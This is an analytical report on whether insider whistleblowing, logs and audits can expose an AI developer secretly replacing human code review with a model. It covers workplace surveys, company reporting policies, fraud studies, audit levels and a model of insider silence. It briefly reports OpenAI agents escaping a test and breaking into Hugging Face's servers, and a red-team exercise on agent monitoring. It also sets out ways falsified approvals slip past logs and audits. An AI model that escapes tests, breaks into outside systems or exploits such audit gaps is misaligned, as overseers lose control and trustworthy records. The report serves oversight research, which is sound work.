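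Worldwide figures are higher. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023) covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. The median share who had seen misconduct in the past year was 65%, and 72% of witnesses said they had reported it.

Other surveys give different answers. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies, found that only half of employees who witness misconduct report it. In a survey of over 12,000 employees in 16 countries, just 25% had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity in the past year, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). Differences in the questions probably explain much of that gap. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative counts anyone who saw at least one of 26 specific kinds of misconduct,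 and a list like that reminds people of incidents they would otherwise forget or excuse.

Self-reported rates may be too high. People like to think they would speak up, and nobody checks their answers. Privately telling a manager may count as a report, although it takes much less courage than giving documents to a regulator. And because the survey groups all 26 kinds of misconduct together, a worker who reported a bully but ignored a falsified record may still count as someone who reports misconduct.

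The retaliation figures could be too high or too low. They measure what employees perceived, and a bad performance review after a report is sometimes deserved. But the worldwide survey included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job for reporting and had not found another.

Senior people often stay silent too. In the accounting firm EY's *Global Integrity Report* survey, 43% of board members said they had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct in the previous two years, against 19% of employees. Board members may hear about more misconduct, so they aren't necessarily less willing to report it. Hotlines haven't solved the problem. According to Personnel Today's *Hotlines fail to quell concerns over whistleblowing at global businesses*, 54% of hotline users in EY's survey had faced pressure not to use one.

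At the imagined AI developer, where a model secretly approves 700 changes a week under engineers' names, 64% is probably too high an estimate of the reporting rate. The witnesses in these surveys had already decided that what they saw was misconduct, but some of the twelve people who know the developer's secret may not consider it misconduct.

### Thirty people who spoke up

Beri and Baker studied people known to have reported something. They randomly picked 30 cases, all from 1970 or later, from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group in Washington. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, working mainly from interviews and press reports.

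At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. The clear exceptions were Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who exposed wrongdoing by an energy company. This is only weak evidence that insiders uncover more wrongdoing than anyone else, because an auditor who finds a fraud during a normal audit rarely ends up on a list of whistleblowers.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The share is 57% if none of the cases with missing information involved retaliation, and 67% if all of them did. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of the whistleblowers, and reporting harmed the careers of 43–57%. At least four received death threats.

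Ongoing wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years, but at least two thirds of all the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Much of that time therefore probably passed before they discovered the problem, or after they first reported it and nobody stopped it.

Over time, the whistleblowers turned increasingly to people outside the organisation. A reporter who has worked with many whistleblowers describes the same progression in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. In his experience, almost all of them raised concerns informally, usually more than once, and then tried an official channel before approaching the press.

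The study's main weakness is that it includes only known successes, leaving out wrongdoing that nobody reported and reports that led nowhere. It therefore can't show what share of insiders speak up. Even if a fear silenced nine insiders out of ten, the sample would include only those who overcame it. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish as data. The sample also favours famous cases, which may be why only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity.

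The 30 also differ from the likely witnesses to a partial removal of human oversight. At least 90% of the 30 understood the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. An engineer who adds one filter to the approval software, or a reviewer who finds a few approvals she doesn't remember, would know much less.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the letters of 2024

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company, to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Former employees wrote that they had stood to lose millions of dollars. OpenAI has since removed the policy, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

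An agreement like this silences people when they would otherwise be freest to talk. A former employee no longer has a job to lose, and she may know exactly how the company reviewed its models' work up to the week she left. But the company can still pressure her by threatening to take away shares she has already earned.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future, more capable AI, did speak out when he left that month. *OpenAI Exodus* recounts that he revealed his team had been short of resources and that OpenAI had not given the team the computing power it had publicly promised. Outsiders could hardly have checked whether OpenAI had kept that promise.

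In June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two had worked at Google DeepMind, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. Only seven gave their names, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

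The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to create ways for staff to contact the board, regulators and outside organisations anonymously. OpenAI replied that it agreed that debate was important and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

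Six of the thirteen people who signed a public letter kept their names off it, which is decent evidence that even the most committed critics feared retaliation, though thirteen signatures can't show how most staff felt.

In July the press reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the SEC. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they wrote that the company's agreements could penalise workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower awards. Transformer reports that the agreements appeared to require employees to get permission before approaching a regulator, and that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked the company to explain its protections, saying that chief executive Sam Altman's public comments did not match reports of what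 OpenAI had done (Warren and Trahan).

### What the companies promise now

OpenAI published its policy for reporting concerns in October 2024, before any other leading AI company. In January 2026 it replaced that three-page document with a thirteen-page one. The support group AIWI, which had sent OpenAI comments on the old version, considers the new one the most comprehensive in the industry (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

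OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers contractors as well as employees. It allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation. Staff may go to a government authority at any time without telling the company. But the policy treats two kinds of report very differently:

- *Misconduct* includes breaking the law and intentionally violating OpenAI's own AI safety policies. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days.
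- *AI safety concerns* include failures to comply with OpenAI's published safety framework. The compliance team reviews these with experts and can pass them to senior leaders or a board committee. It can also conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the right people have already considered. The policy states that this is not a formal investigation.

Suppose the imagined developer had the same policy, and an engineer who maintains its approval software reported that a model was doing most of the code review. The compliance team might treat this as a safety concern, find that two executives had approved the arrangement after a proper discussion, and close the matter. The engineer would do better to report that the software enters engineers' names on reviews they never did, because a false record is much harder to describe as a business decision.

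AIWI found other gaps in OpenAI's policy, which offers no appeal and no figures on how well the system works. Its promises may not be legally binding, since American technology companies normally reserve the right to dismiss staff without giving a reason. AIWI adds that the policy doesn't expressly commit OpenAI to some requirements of California's SB 53, such as monthly updates to the person who reported.

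Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public. Reports go to the executive responsible for that framework or, if they concern him, to Anthropic's president. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic was the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system. It had not committed to publishing the results.

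The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has scored companies' reporting policies and graded their governance more broadly:

| Company | Policy public by January 2026? | Policy score out of 10, November 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In part | 4.7 | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | C |
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 | C- |
| Meta | No | 2.2 | D+ |
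| xAI | No | 1.0 | F |
| Alibaba | No clear channel | 0.5 | D- |
| Z.ai | No clear channel | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | No clear channel | 0 | F |

The policy scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). None of the companies scored well. In an earlier round in July 2025, the institute gave ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, a score of 8.35. Google's score more than tripled between the two rounds, which could reflect a better policy or just better information about it.

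The governance grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also reflect company structure and how companies have treated people who spoke up. The reviewers considered Meta's written policy reasonable but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company. Another company, which AIWI has not named, threatened AIWI with legal action over its campaign for companies to publish their reporting policies.

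A good internal channel can still expose the person who uses it. According to AIWI, 75% of successful whistleblowers to the SEC in 2021 had first reported internally, compared with 95% of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These figures describe different groups, so they don't measure the added risk precisely. The likely reason for the difference is that an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

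Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company gave him a formal warning after he sent the board a memo about weak security. He says it later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* quotes his account at length, but that account is only one side of the story.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The company said on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details.

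The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job.

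Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

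The last two accounts come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Koch leads AIWI, and the three argue strongly for the researchers. They point out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

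The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and it may be unable to explain a leak without revealing more of what leaked. But the researchers have given specific accounts, and OpenAI has not. The three cases may also have different causes, since Wang's, by her account, had nothing to do with outside evaluators.

Korbak's case matters most for detecting the secret removal of human oversight because he had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. Evaluators depend on people like him to explain what a company's records mean and what they leave out. Without a frank employee, an evaluator at the imagined developer would have only the falsified approval records.

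The dismissals could make such employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell how much they may safely say to an evaluator, so they may say as little as possible. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have already discouraged open disagreement. That is plausible, but nobody has published evidence that OpenAI's staff have changed their behavior.

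The outside authorities to which OpenAI's reporting policy always lets staff report are all government bodies, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. SB 53 doesn't list private evaluators as recipients of protected reports either. An employee who tells an evaluator about a false approval record therefore depends on the company agreeing that the conversation was part of her job. Companies could fix this by explicitly allowing staff to tell their evaluators anything relevant to the evaluation.

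### Why staff may not report a partial removal

No survey or experiment has tested how employees react when a company quietly drops part of its promised human review. There are good reasons to expect fewer reports than if the company dropped all of it, but those reasons are conjecture.

Staff may disagree about whether the company has broken its promise. Beri and Baker warn that violations of AI rules may not be obvious. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was well-intentioned, well-reasoned and properly debated, and adds that if so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for an ordinary argument about safety testing, but an employee could easily apply it to a broken promise, since the executives who drop human review may have debated it carefully and meant well.

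Companies also keep revising their promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. An engineer who has seen her company abandon one safety commitment may assume it has also dropped its promise of human review.

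Gradual change makes a breach harder to recognise. Suppose the developer's model takes over the review of ten more of the 1,000 weekly changes each week. It would be reviewing 700 after 70 weeks, and no week would look very different from the one before. The company promised that a human would review every change, so it would have broken that promise in the first week, when humans still reviewed 99% of them. An engineer who joined a year later would think it normal for a model to approve half the code.

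Safety work at technology companies can decline in a similar way. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern in which executives lose enthusiasm for a safety team and gradually cut its funding, until some of its members speak out. Those members have a team's purpose to defend, whereas engineers who review code as one task among many may be glad to do less of it.

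Many insiders may also approve of the automation. This could be the biggest obstacle to reporting, because most whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to act for moral reasons. An engineer who believes that the model catches more bugs than her tired colleagues may see the broken promise as a technicality that isn't worth risking her career over. Social pressure would also discourage her from reporting. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as fairly tight-knit, so she could lose friends as well as her job.

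Researchers could test much of this with an inexpensive survey. They could tell engineers at AI developers about a company's promise, vary the share of changes that skip human review from 1% to 100%, and ask whether the company had broken its word and whether they would report it. The answers would overstate how many people would report, for the same reasons as in workplace surveys, but the difference in answers between a small removal of review and a complete one would still be informative.

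Independent advice could help staff who are unsure whether they have seen a breach. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office provide it, and AIWI already runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously question independent experts without revealing confidential information. For example, an employee could ask whether a company that promised review by a named engineer breaks that promise if it lets a model approve changes in the engineer's name. The service would do little to encourage a report from someone who already knows this is a breach but prefers the new system.

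## How do insiders compare with logs and audits?

Tips expose more known frauds than audits or automated monitoring do, and more than half of those tips come from employees. But most of these frauds were thefts that the employer wanted to stop, whereas the employer itself carries out the secret removal of human oversight. An insider who reports a removal may have no proof, and may need an auditor with access to the company's logs to find some.

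### How organisations discover theft

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asks examiners every two years about cases they have handled. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| What first exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Median time the fraud had run |
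|---|---|---|
| A tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring | A few percent | 7 months |
| External audit | A few percent | 18 months |

Employees sent 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds, far more than internal audit did. Customers sent 21% and suppliers 11%.

Automated monitoring was faster than tips but found far fewer frauds, probably partly because the software flags only patterns that someone thought to look for. The frauds it caught may also have been unusually easy to spot, in which case it would not have caught the others in seven months.

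Fraudsters often falsify the records that auditors rely on. They created false paper documents in 39% of ACFE's cases and false electronic ones in 28%. Seniority also seems to help them avoid detection. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with eight months for frauds by ordinary employees, so a removal of oversight that executives approved may also be hard to expose.

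Organisations with a formal reporting channel discovered frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. The channels may explain only part of the difference, since organisations that set them up are probably also better at catching fraud in other ways.

### Who exposes a company's own deception?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied something closer to secret removal, companies accused of misleading their investors. The researchers started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped weak cases, such as those that courts dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles on each to identify whose actions first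 led to its exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

The company itself revealed the problem in 64 cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152 cases, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the SEC 7%. The employees' true share may be higher, because a case would count as exposed by journalists even if an employee had secretly tipped them off.

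Rewards appear to make a large difference. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where rewards are common, against 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues checked several other explanations for this gap. Health care did not have more frivolous lawsuits, and the gap remained after they allowed for how heavily regulated and how hierarchical each industry was. But employees exposed only 27 frauds in the whole sample, so the health-care figure is based on very few cases.

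Auditors had good reason to keep quiet about fraud. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light some other way. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor would give that auditor the same reason to keep quiet.

Stricter duties may lead auditors to expose more fraud. After a new auditing standard in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of exposed frauds that they uncovered rose from 6% to 24%. The Enron scandal had also frightened auditors by then, so the standard can't explain the whole increase. The researchers found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect on employees.

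### How much fraud does nobody find?

Studies of exposed frauds can't show how many stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate this. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies when the scandal at its client Enron broke in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who were anxious not to miss an old fraud. Journalists and investors who profit from falling share prices also looked for fraud at these companies.

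The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, and the researchers found support for this in eight measures of fraud and suspicious accounting from 1998–2000. It also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud those clients had already begun. If both assumptions are true, dividing the rate of exposed fraud at other companies by the rate at former Andersen clients gives the share of frauds that normally come to light. For example, if fraud emerged at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, normal scrutiny would be catching one fraud in three.

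The researchers' best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24–45%. Estimates for particular kinds of misconduct ranged from 29% to 52%. These figures are upper limits because, if the new auditors missed some frauds, there were more frauds than the method assumes and normal scrutiny caught a smaller share of them.

### Why these rates don't carry over to human oversight

These percentages don't measure the chance that someone would expose a secret removal of human oversight. The 43% in ACFE's study is the share of discovered frauds that were found through a tip. It could be the same whether half of all witnesses reported what they saw or only one in fifty did.

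The kind of wrongdoing is also different. ACFE defines occupational fraud as enriching oneself by misusing an employer's resources, and 90% of its cases involved stealing or misusing the employer's assets. The employer was the victim, so its managers and internal auditors wanted to catch the culprit.

At the imagined AI developer, a model secretly approves 700 of the 1,000 weekly code changes under engineers' names, and this arrangement is company policy. Internal audit and management review together exposed 28% of the frauds in ACFE's study, but here they would report to the executives who know the secret. Whistleblowers in the study who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, who at the AI developer might be one of the two managers who already know. Customers and suppliers sent about a third of the tips in the study, but they never see a code review.

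Insiders would therefore probably reveal a larger share of the removals that came to light, but fewer removals would come to light overall.

The studies of corporate fraud are a better guide because the company was usually the deceiver in them, but they cover only deception that mattered to shareholders. A missing code review might never affect the share price, and no investor makes money by discovering one. Public companies must also have their accounts audited every year, while few laws require audits of code review. If scrutiny catches at most a third of corporate frauds even with these incentives and audits, it probably catches a smaller share of secret removals, although nobody has measured this.

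### What each source can show

The best source of evidence depends on how the company removed the oversight:

| Form of removal | Log | Insider | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step dropped | Shows changes with no approval, if nobody has edited it | Can identify the rule that skips the step | Can match every released change to an approval |
| Nominal approval | Shows approvals made in seconds, but not whether a slower reviewer was thinking | Can say that reviewers have stopped reading, but may struggle to prove it | Can test whether reviewers notice planted errors |
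| AI signs under a name | Often looks complete and normal | Can deny having made an approval, or explain how the software adds names | Can question the named people and check who or what had access to their accounts |
| Decisions reclassified | Shows fewer cases in the reviewed category | Can explain who changed the definition and why | Can compare the new definition with the public promise |

The great advantage of a log is that it can cover every decision. If a company makes a thousand changes a week and drops the approval step for one in a hundred, an engineer may never come across a case, but a simple program can find all ten in moments. A log that hasn't been falsified is therefore better than any witness at detecting this crude kind of partial removal.

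Approval times help detect nominal approval, as they did at Cigna, because nobody can read a long change in two seconds. But a reviewer who opens a change, answers email for ten minutes and then clicks "approve" leaves the same record as one who spent those ten minutes reading it. A company that expects auditors to check the timing can tell its reviewers to wait before approving.

Logs are weakest against false signatures. The AI developer's log looks complete, and technology that makes later edits visible would not help, because the entries were false from the beginning. An auditor could more usefully compare the log with records that the twelve people in the secret forgot to falsify. The software enters about 35 false approvals a week under the name of each of the twenty reviewing engineers, so the log might show 35 approvals by an engineer who was on holiday that week. This check would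 fail if the developer had programmed the software to skip anyone on leave.

An insider can supply evidence that no log contains, such as a manager's spoken instruction to stop reading and keep approving. But that evidence may be one person's word against the company's.

Auditors can test some claims directly, for example by slipping a harmless but obvious error into several changes and seeing whether anyone objects. If the reviewers approve every change, they are not reading them. Objections would prove less at the AI developer, because the reviewing model might catch the errors and an engineer would be listed in the log as having caught them.

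### A tip tells an auditor where to look

An auditor needs a tip more when human review has been removed from only a small share of changes. Suppose an auditor picks changes at random from the past month and asks the engineer named on each one whether she reviewed it. If 70% of the approvals are false, checking three changes gives a better than 95% chance of finding at least one false approval. If 10% are false, the auditor has to check about 30 changes for the same chance, and if 1% are false, about 300.

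Now suppose the false 1% are all changes to the monitoring code's alarm thresholds, and an insider tells the auditor this. The auditor can check a handful of those changes instead of 300 chosen at random. Without the tip, an auditor who checked 30 changes would have about a three-in-four chance of finding nothing wrong, and might then report that human review was working.

A worker's tip exposed false test records for Boeing's 787 airliner. The worker, in South Carolina, noticed an irregularity in a required test where the wings join the body of the aircraft, and told a manager. Boeing then found that several people had recorded the test as complete without doing it, as Johnson reported in *Boeing faces new FAA probe* (2024). The company told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, which opened an investigation into whether employees had falsified records.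 Boeing said its engineers had found no immediate danger to flights.

Anyone who read only the paperwork would have thought the test had been done. After the worker reported the problem, Boeing knew which test to doubt and could run it on aircraft still in the factory. The FAA also required a plan for aircraft already flying.

It is harder to check afterwards whether a code review happened. An auditor can ask someone to review the change again, but a second review doesn't show whether there was a first. The best evidence may be the memory of the engineer listed as the reviewer, so it makes sense to ask about recent changes, which the engineer is more likely to remember.

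Boeing also had reasons to take the report seriously. Boeing said the workers had broken company policy, and it was under intense pressure after a panel blew out of one of its 737 Max aircraft in flight that January. Reporting to a manager would be much riskier at the AI developer, because company policy there is to break the promise.

### Auditors depend on what they can see

Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm, who described an audit as checking a company's accounts "based on information that the company itself provides". This is a serious limitation when the company is hiding something. Australia's Ombudsman cleared the Robodebt scheme after officials gave a false explanation of their legal advice. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes research that attributed weak audits partly to managers who screened information and interviews before auditors received them.

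Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit for leading AI developers, which differ in how far the auditors have to trust the company:

| Level | Typical length | Access to staff | Ability to detect deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Interviews with key staff | None |
| 2 | Months | Interviews across several departments | Poor, especially if the concealment is long-running or sophisticated |
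| 3 | Several years | Interviews with all relevant staff | Good in most cases |
| 4 | Continuous | Interviews and inspections at short notice | Very good, except against entirely new techniques |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only first-level audits were achievable immediately. They expected second-level audits to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought the third and fourth levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000–$600,000 and that a second-level audit might cost $1 million or more.

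A first-level audit is poorly suited to finding secret removal, because the removal is deliberately concealed. A second-level audit can catch gaps between a company's policy and its practice, but only in the areas the auditors examine. The auditors also assume that those areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. The AI developer could exploit both assumptions by steering the auditors towards the 300 changes that engineers do review.

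Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors may examine a company's best-behaved system and overlook a riskier one. For instance, internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product. A developer might have people review every change to its chatbot but let a model approve changes to the code that trains the next chatbot.

Recent outside investigations have had very different levels of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. By contrast, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes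 a three-week exercise in which two outsiders had access to OpenAI's internal code and about a dozen of its technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in how the company monitors its agents.

An experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that catching a dishonest company takes a different kind of evidence, not just more of the same. They trained software to audit 1,500 small models whose developer sometimes replaced a model's real response with its response to a different input. Access to the models' inner workings made the biggest difference to spotting the substitutions. When the task was to measure bias and the developer reported responses honestly, more data and computing power helped more. The parallel with code review is loose, but an auditor who already has 1,000 falsified approvals would likewise learn little from 1,000 more, and could learn more from talking to one of the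 engineers named in them than from all the approvals.

### How to interview staff without exposing them

Employees have several reasons to withhold information from auditors. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research in which groups behaved more dishonestly when they shared a reward. This could apply to staff who all gain when their company releases a model or its value rises. Employees may also fear breaching a confidentiality agreement, or saying something that could later be used in a lawsuit against the company. The paper recommends private interviews, anonymous surveys and having management explain clearly what staff may tell the auditors.

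Anonymous surveys protect people best when many people could have given the same answer. Only four engineers maintain the AI developer's approval software, so a survey of that team would offer them little protection. An auditor could survey the whole engineering department instead.

Auditors can also design interviews so that nobody has to act as a whistleblower. Suppose an auditor meets each of the twenty reviewing engineers alone, shows them ten approvals from the past week under their name, and asks them to describe the changes. On average, each engineer would recognise three. The engineers don't have to accuse anyone or even know that there is a secret, and because all twenty would give similar answers, the company couldn't single one out for punishment. The auditor should choose the engineers and the approvals, so managers can't prepare people or pick convenient examples.

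This approach works well against false signatures because the reviewing engineers don't know about them. Nominal approval is harder to expose because hurried reviewers know they haven't been reading the changes and may worry about being blamed. An auditor could instead ask how long a proper review takes and how many changes each engineer has to approve in a day. If a proper review takes an hour and each engineer has to approve forty changes a day, the auditor can tell that most changes aren't being properly reviewed, even if nobody admits it.

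SB 53 does not list private auditors as recipients of protected reports, so the contract between the auditor and the developer should release staff from confidentiality agreements for the audit and forbid retaliation for anything they say. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels and rewards for whistleblowers as part of the most demanding audits. They add that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Refusing private interviews could count as refusing access.

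An audit can expose a whistleblower even if the auditor never reveals their name. If an auditor arrives a week after an engineer complained to her manager, the company may guess that she reported it. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) proposes choosing which companies to audit partly at random, so that any audit could have happened by chance.

This protection limits how much an auditor can act on a tip. Suppose an auditor oversees ten companies and audits one at a time, so each has a 10% chance of being next if the auditor chooses at random. One company thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee has reported it. The auditor wants to guarantee that the choice of audits can't raise the company's chance of guessing correctly above 55%. A single tip may then raise that company's chance of an audit by at most ten percentage points, to 20%, so the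 auditor would have to ignore most of the information in the tip.

Richter and Kusner's preferred method adds random noise to a running count of the reports about each company and audits the company with the highest total. In their simulations, it chose the most-reported company much more often than a simpler random method that gave the same protection. It works best when one company attracts many more reports than the rest. If only twelve people know a secret, there may be only one report, which the noise would probably hide.

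Regular audits of every developer would largely avoid this problem, since a routine visit would not reveal that there had been a tip. The auditor could ask each developer for the approval records of all its code, take them away, and only then use the tip to decide which records to read first.

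## How much does the silence of insiders prove?

A regulator that has heard nothing from an AI developer's staff for a year should become a little less suspicious of the company. If only twelve employees would know that human oversight had been secretly removed, their silence is weak evidence that it hasn't been, even if each would decide independently whether to report it. Silence from a hundred such employees would be strong evidence if they decided independently, but not if the same fear kept all of them quiet.

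### The chance that somebody speaks

Let N be the number of people who know about a secret removal of oversight, and q the chance that a given one of them makes an effective report within a year. An effective report is one that an authority believes and acts on.

Each person fails to make such a report with probability 1 − q. If people decide independently, the chance that two of them both fail is (1 − q) × (1 − q), and the chance that all N fail is (1 − q)^N. In every other case at least one person succeeds, so the chance of at least one effective report is

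1 − (1 − q)^N

Nobody has measured q at AI companies. The 3% used here is an illustration, but it isn't absurdly low. Suppose half of the insiders who know about the arrangement consider it a breach, and a quarter of that half report it to an authority within the year. If the authority believes half of the reports and acts on half of those, q is about 3%.

At the imagined AI developer, twelve people know that a model approves code changes under engineers' names. If each independently has a 3% chance of exposing this in a year, the chance that none of them does is 0.97^12, or about 69%, which leaves about a 31% chance of an effective report.

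### What a silent year implies

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a secret removal after a silent year. It needs two more illustrative inputs. The first is the prior, which is the regulator's estimate of that probability before the year began, set here at 20%. The second is the chance that an honest developer becomes the subject of a convincing but false report, also illustrative and set at 1%.

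Imagine 1,000 developers, of which 200 have secretly removed oversight and 800 have not. Insiders expose about 61 of the 200, leaving 139 that nobody has reported. False reports hit 8 of the 800, leaving 792. The regulator has therefore heard nothing about 931 developers, and 139 of them, or 15%, have a secret. As a formula:

(0.2 × 0.69) / (0.2 × 0.69 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

A fall from 20% to 15% should hardly change how the regulator treats the company. If only three people would know, as might happen with a partial removal, silence lowers the probability to just 19%. If a hundred would know, it falls to about 1%. How much silence proves therefore depends heavily on how many staff could know, and automation may reduce that number.

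A rival learns even less than a regulator does from hearing nothing, because an insider may have reported months ago to an authority that is still investigating in confidence.

### When everyone is silent for the same reason

The formula assumes that one person's silence reveals nothing about anyone else's. This is unrealistic for colleagues who have the same managers, signed the same confidentiality agreements and saw the same people lose their jobs.

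Suppose that in half of the companies that remove oversight nobody would ever report, while in the other half each person has a 6% chance of making an effective report. The average is still 3%, but the results are very different when many people know:

| People who know | Independent, q = 3%: chance of a report | Independent: probability of removal after a silent year | Half of companies never report: chance of a report | Half never report: probability of removal after a silent year |
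|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 19% | 8% | 19% |
| 12 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 16% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 50% | 11% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 50% | 11% |

If a hundred people know the secret, the probability of removal after a year of silence is now 11% instead of 1%. Raising the number to a thousand makes no visible difference, because the extra 900 would speak only at companies where somebody had almost certainly spoken already. If a quarter of companies were completely silent instead of half, the probability with a hundred people would fall to 6%. When that many people know, making staff less afraid to speak therefore strengthens the evidence from silence more than adding witnesses does.

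Waiting doesn't solve the problem either. After five years without a report from any of the twelve people who would know, the probability that human oversight was removed falls to 4% if each person decides independently whether to report, but only to 12% if insiders at half of companies never report.

Insiders could all stay quiet without being threatened, either because the company's lawyers had given their approval, as at Cigna, or because the insiders all believed the reviewing model does a better job.

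If staff regularly report smaller problems, their silence about the removal of oversight is more reassuring. If a company with thousands of employees produces no reports at all, a regulator should suspect that people are afraid or don't trust the reporting channel.

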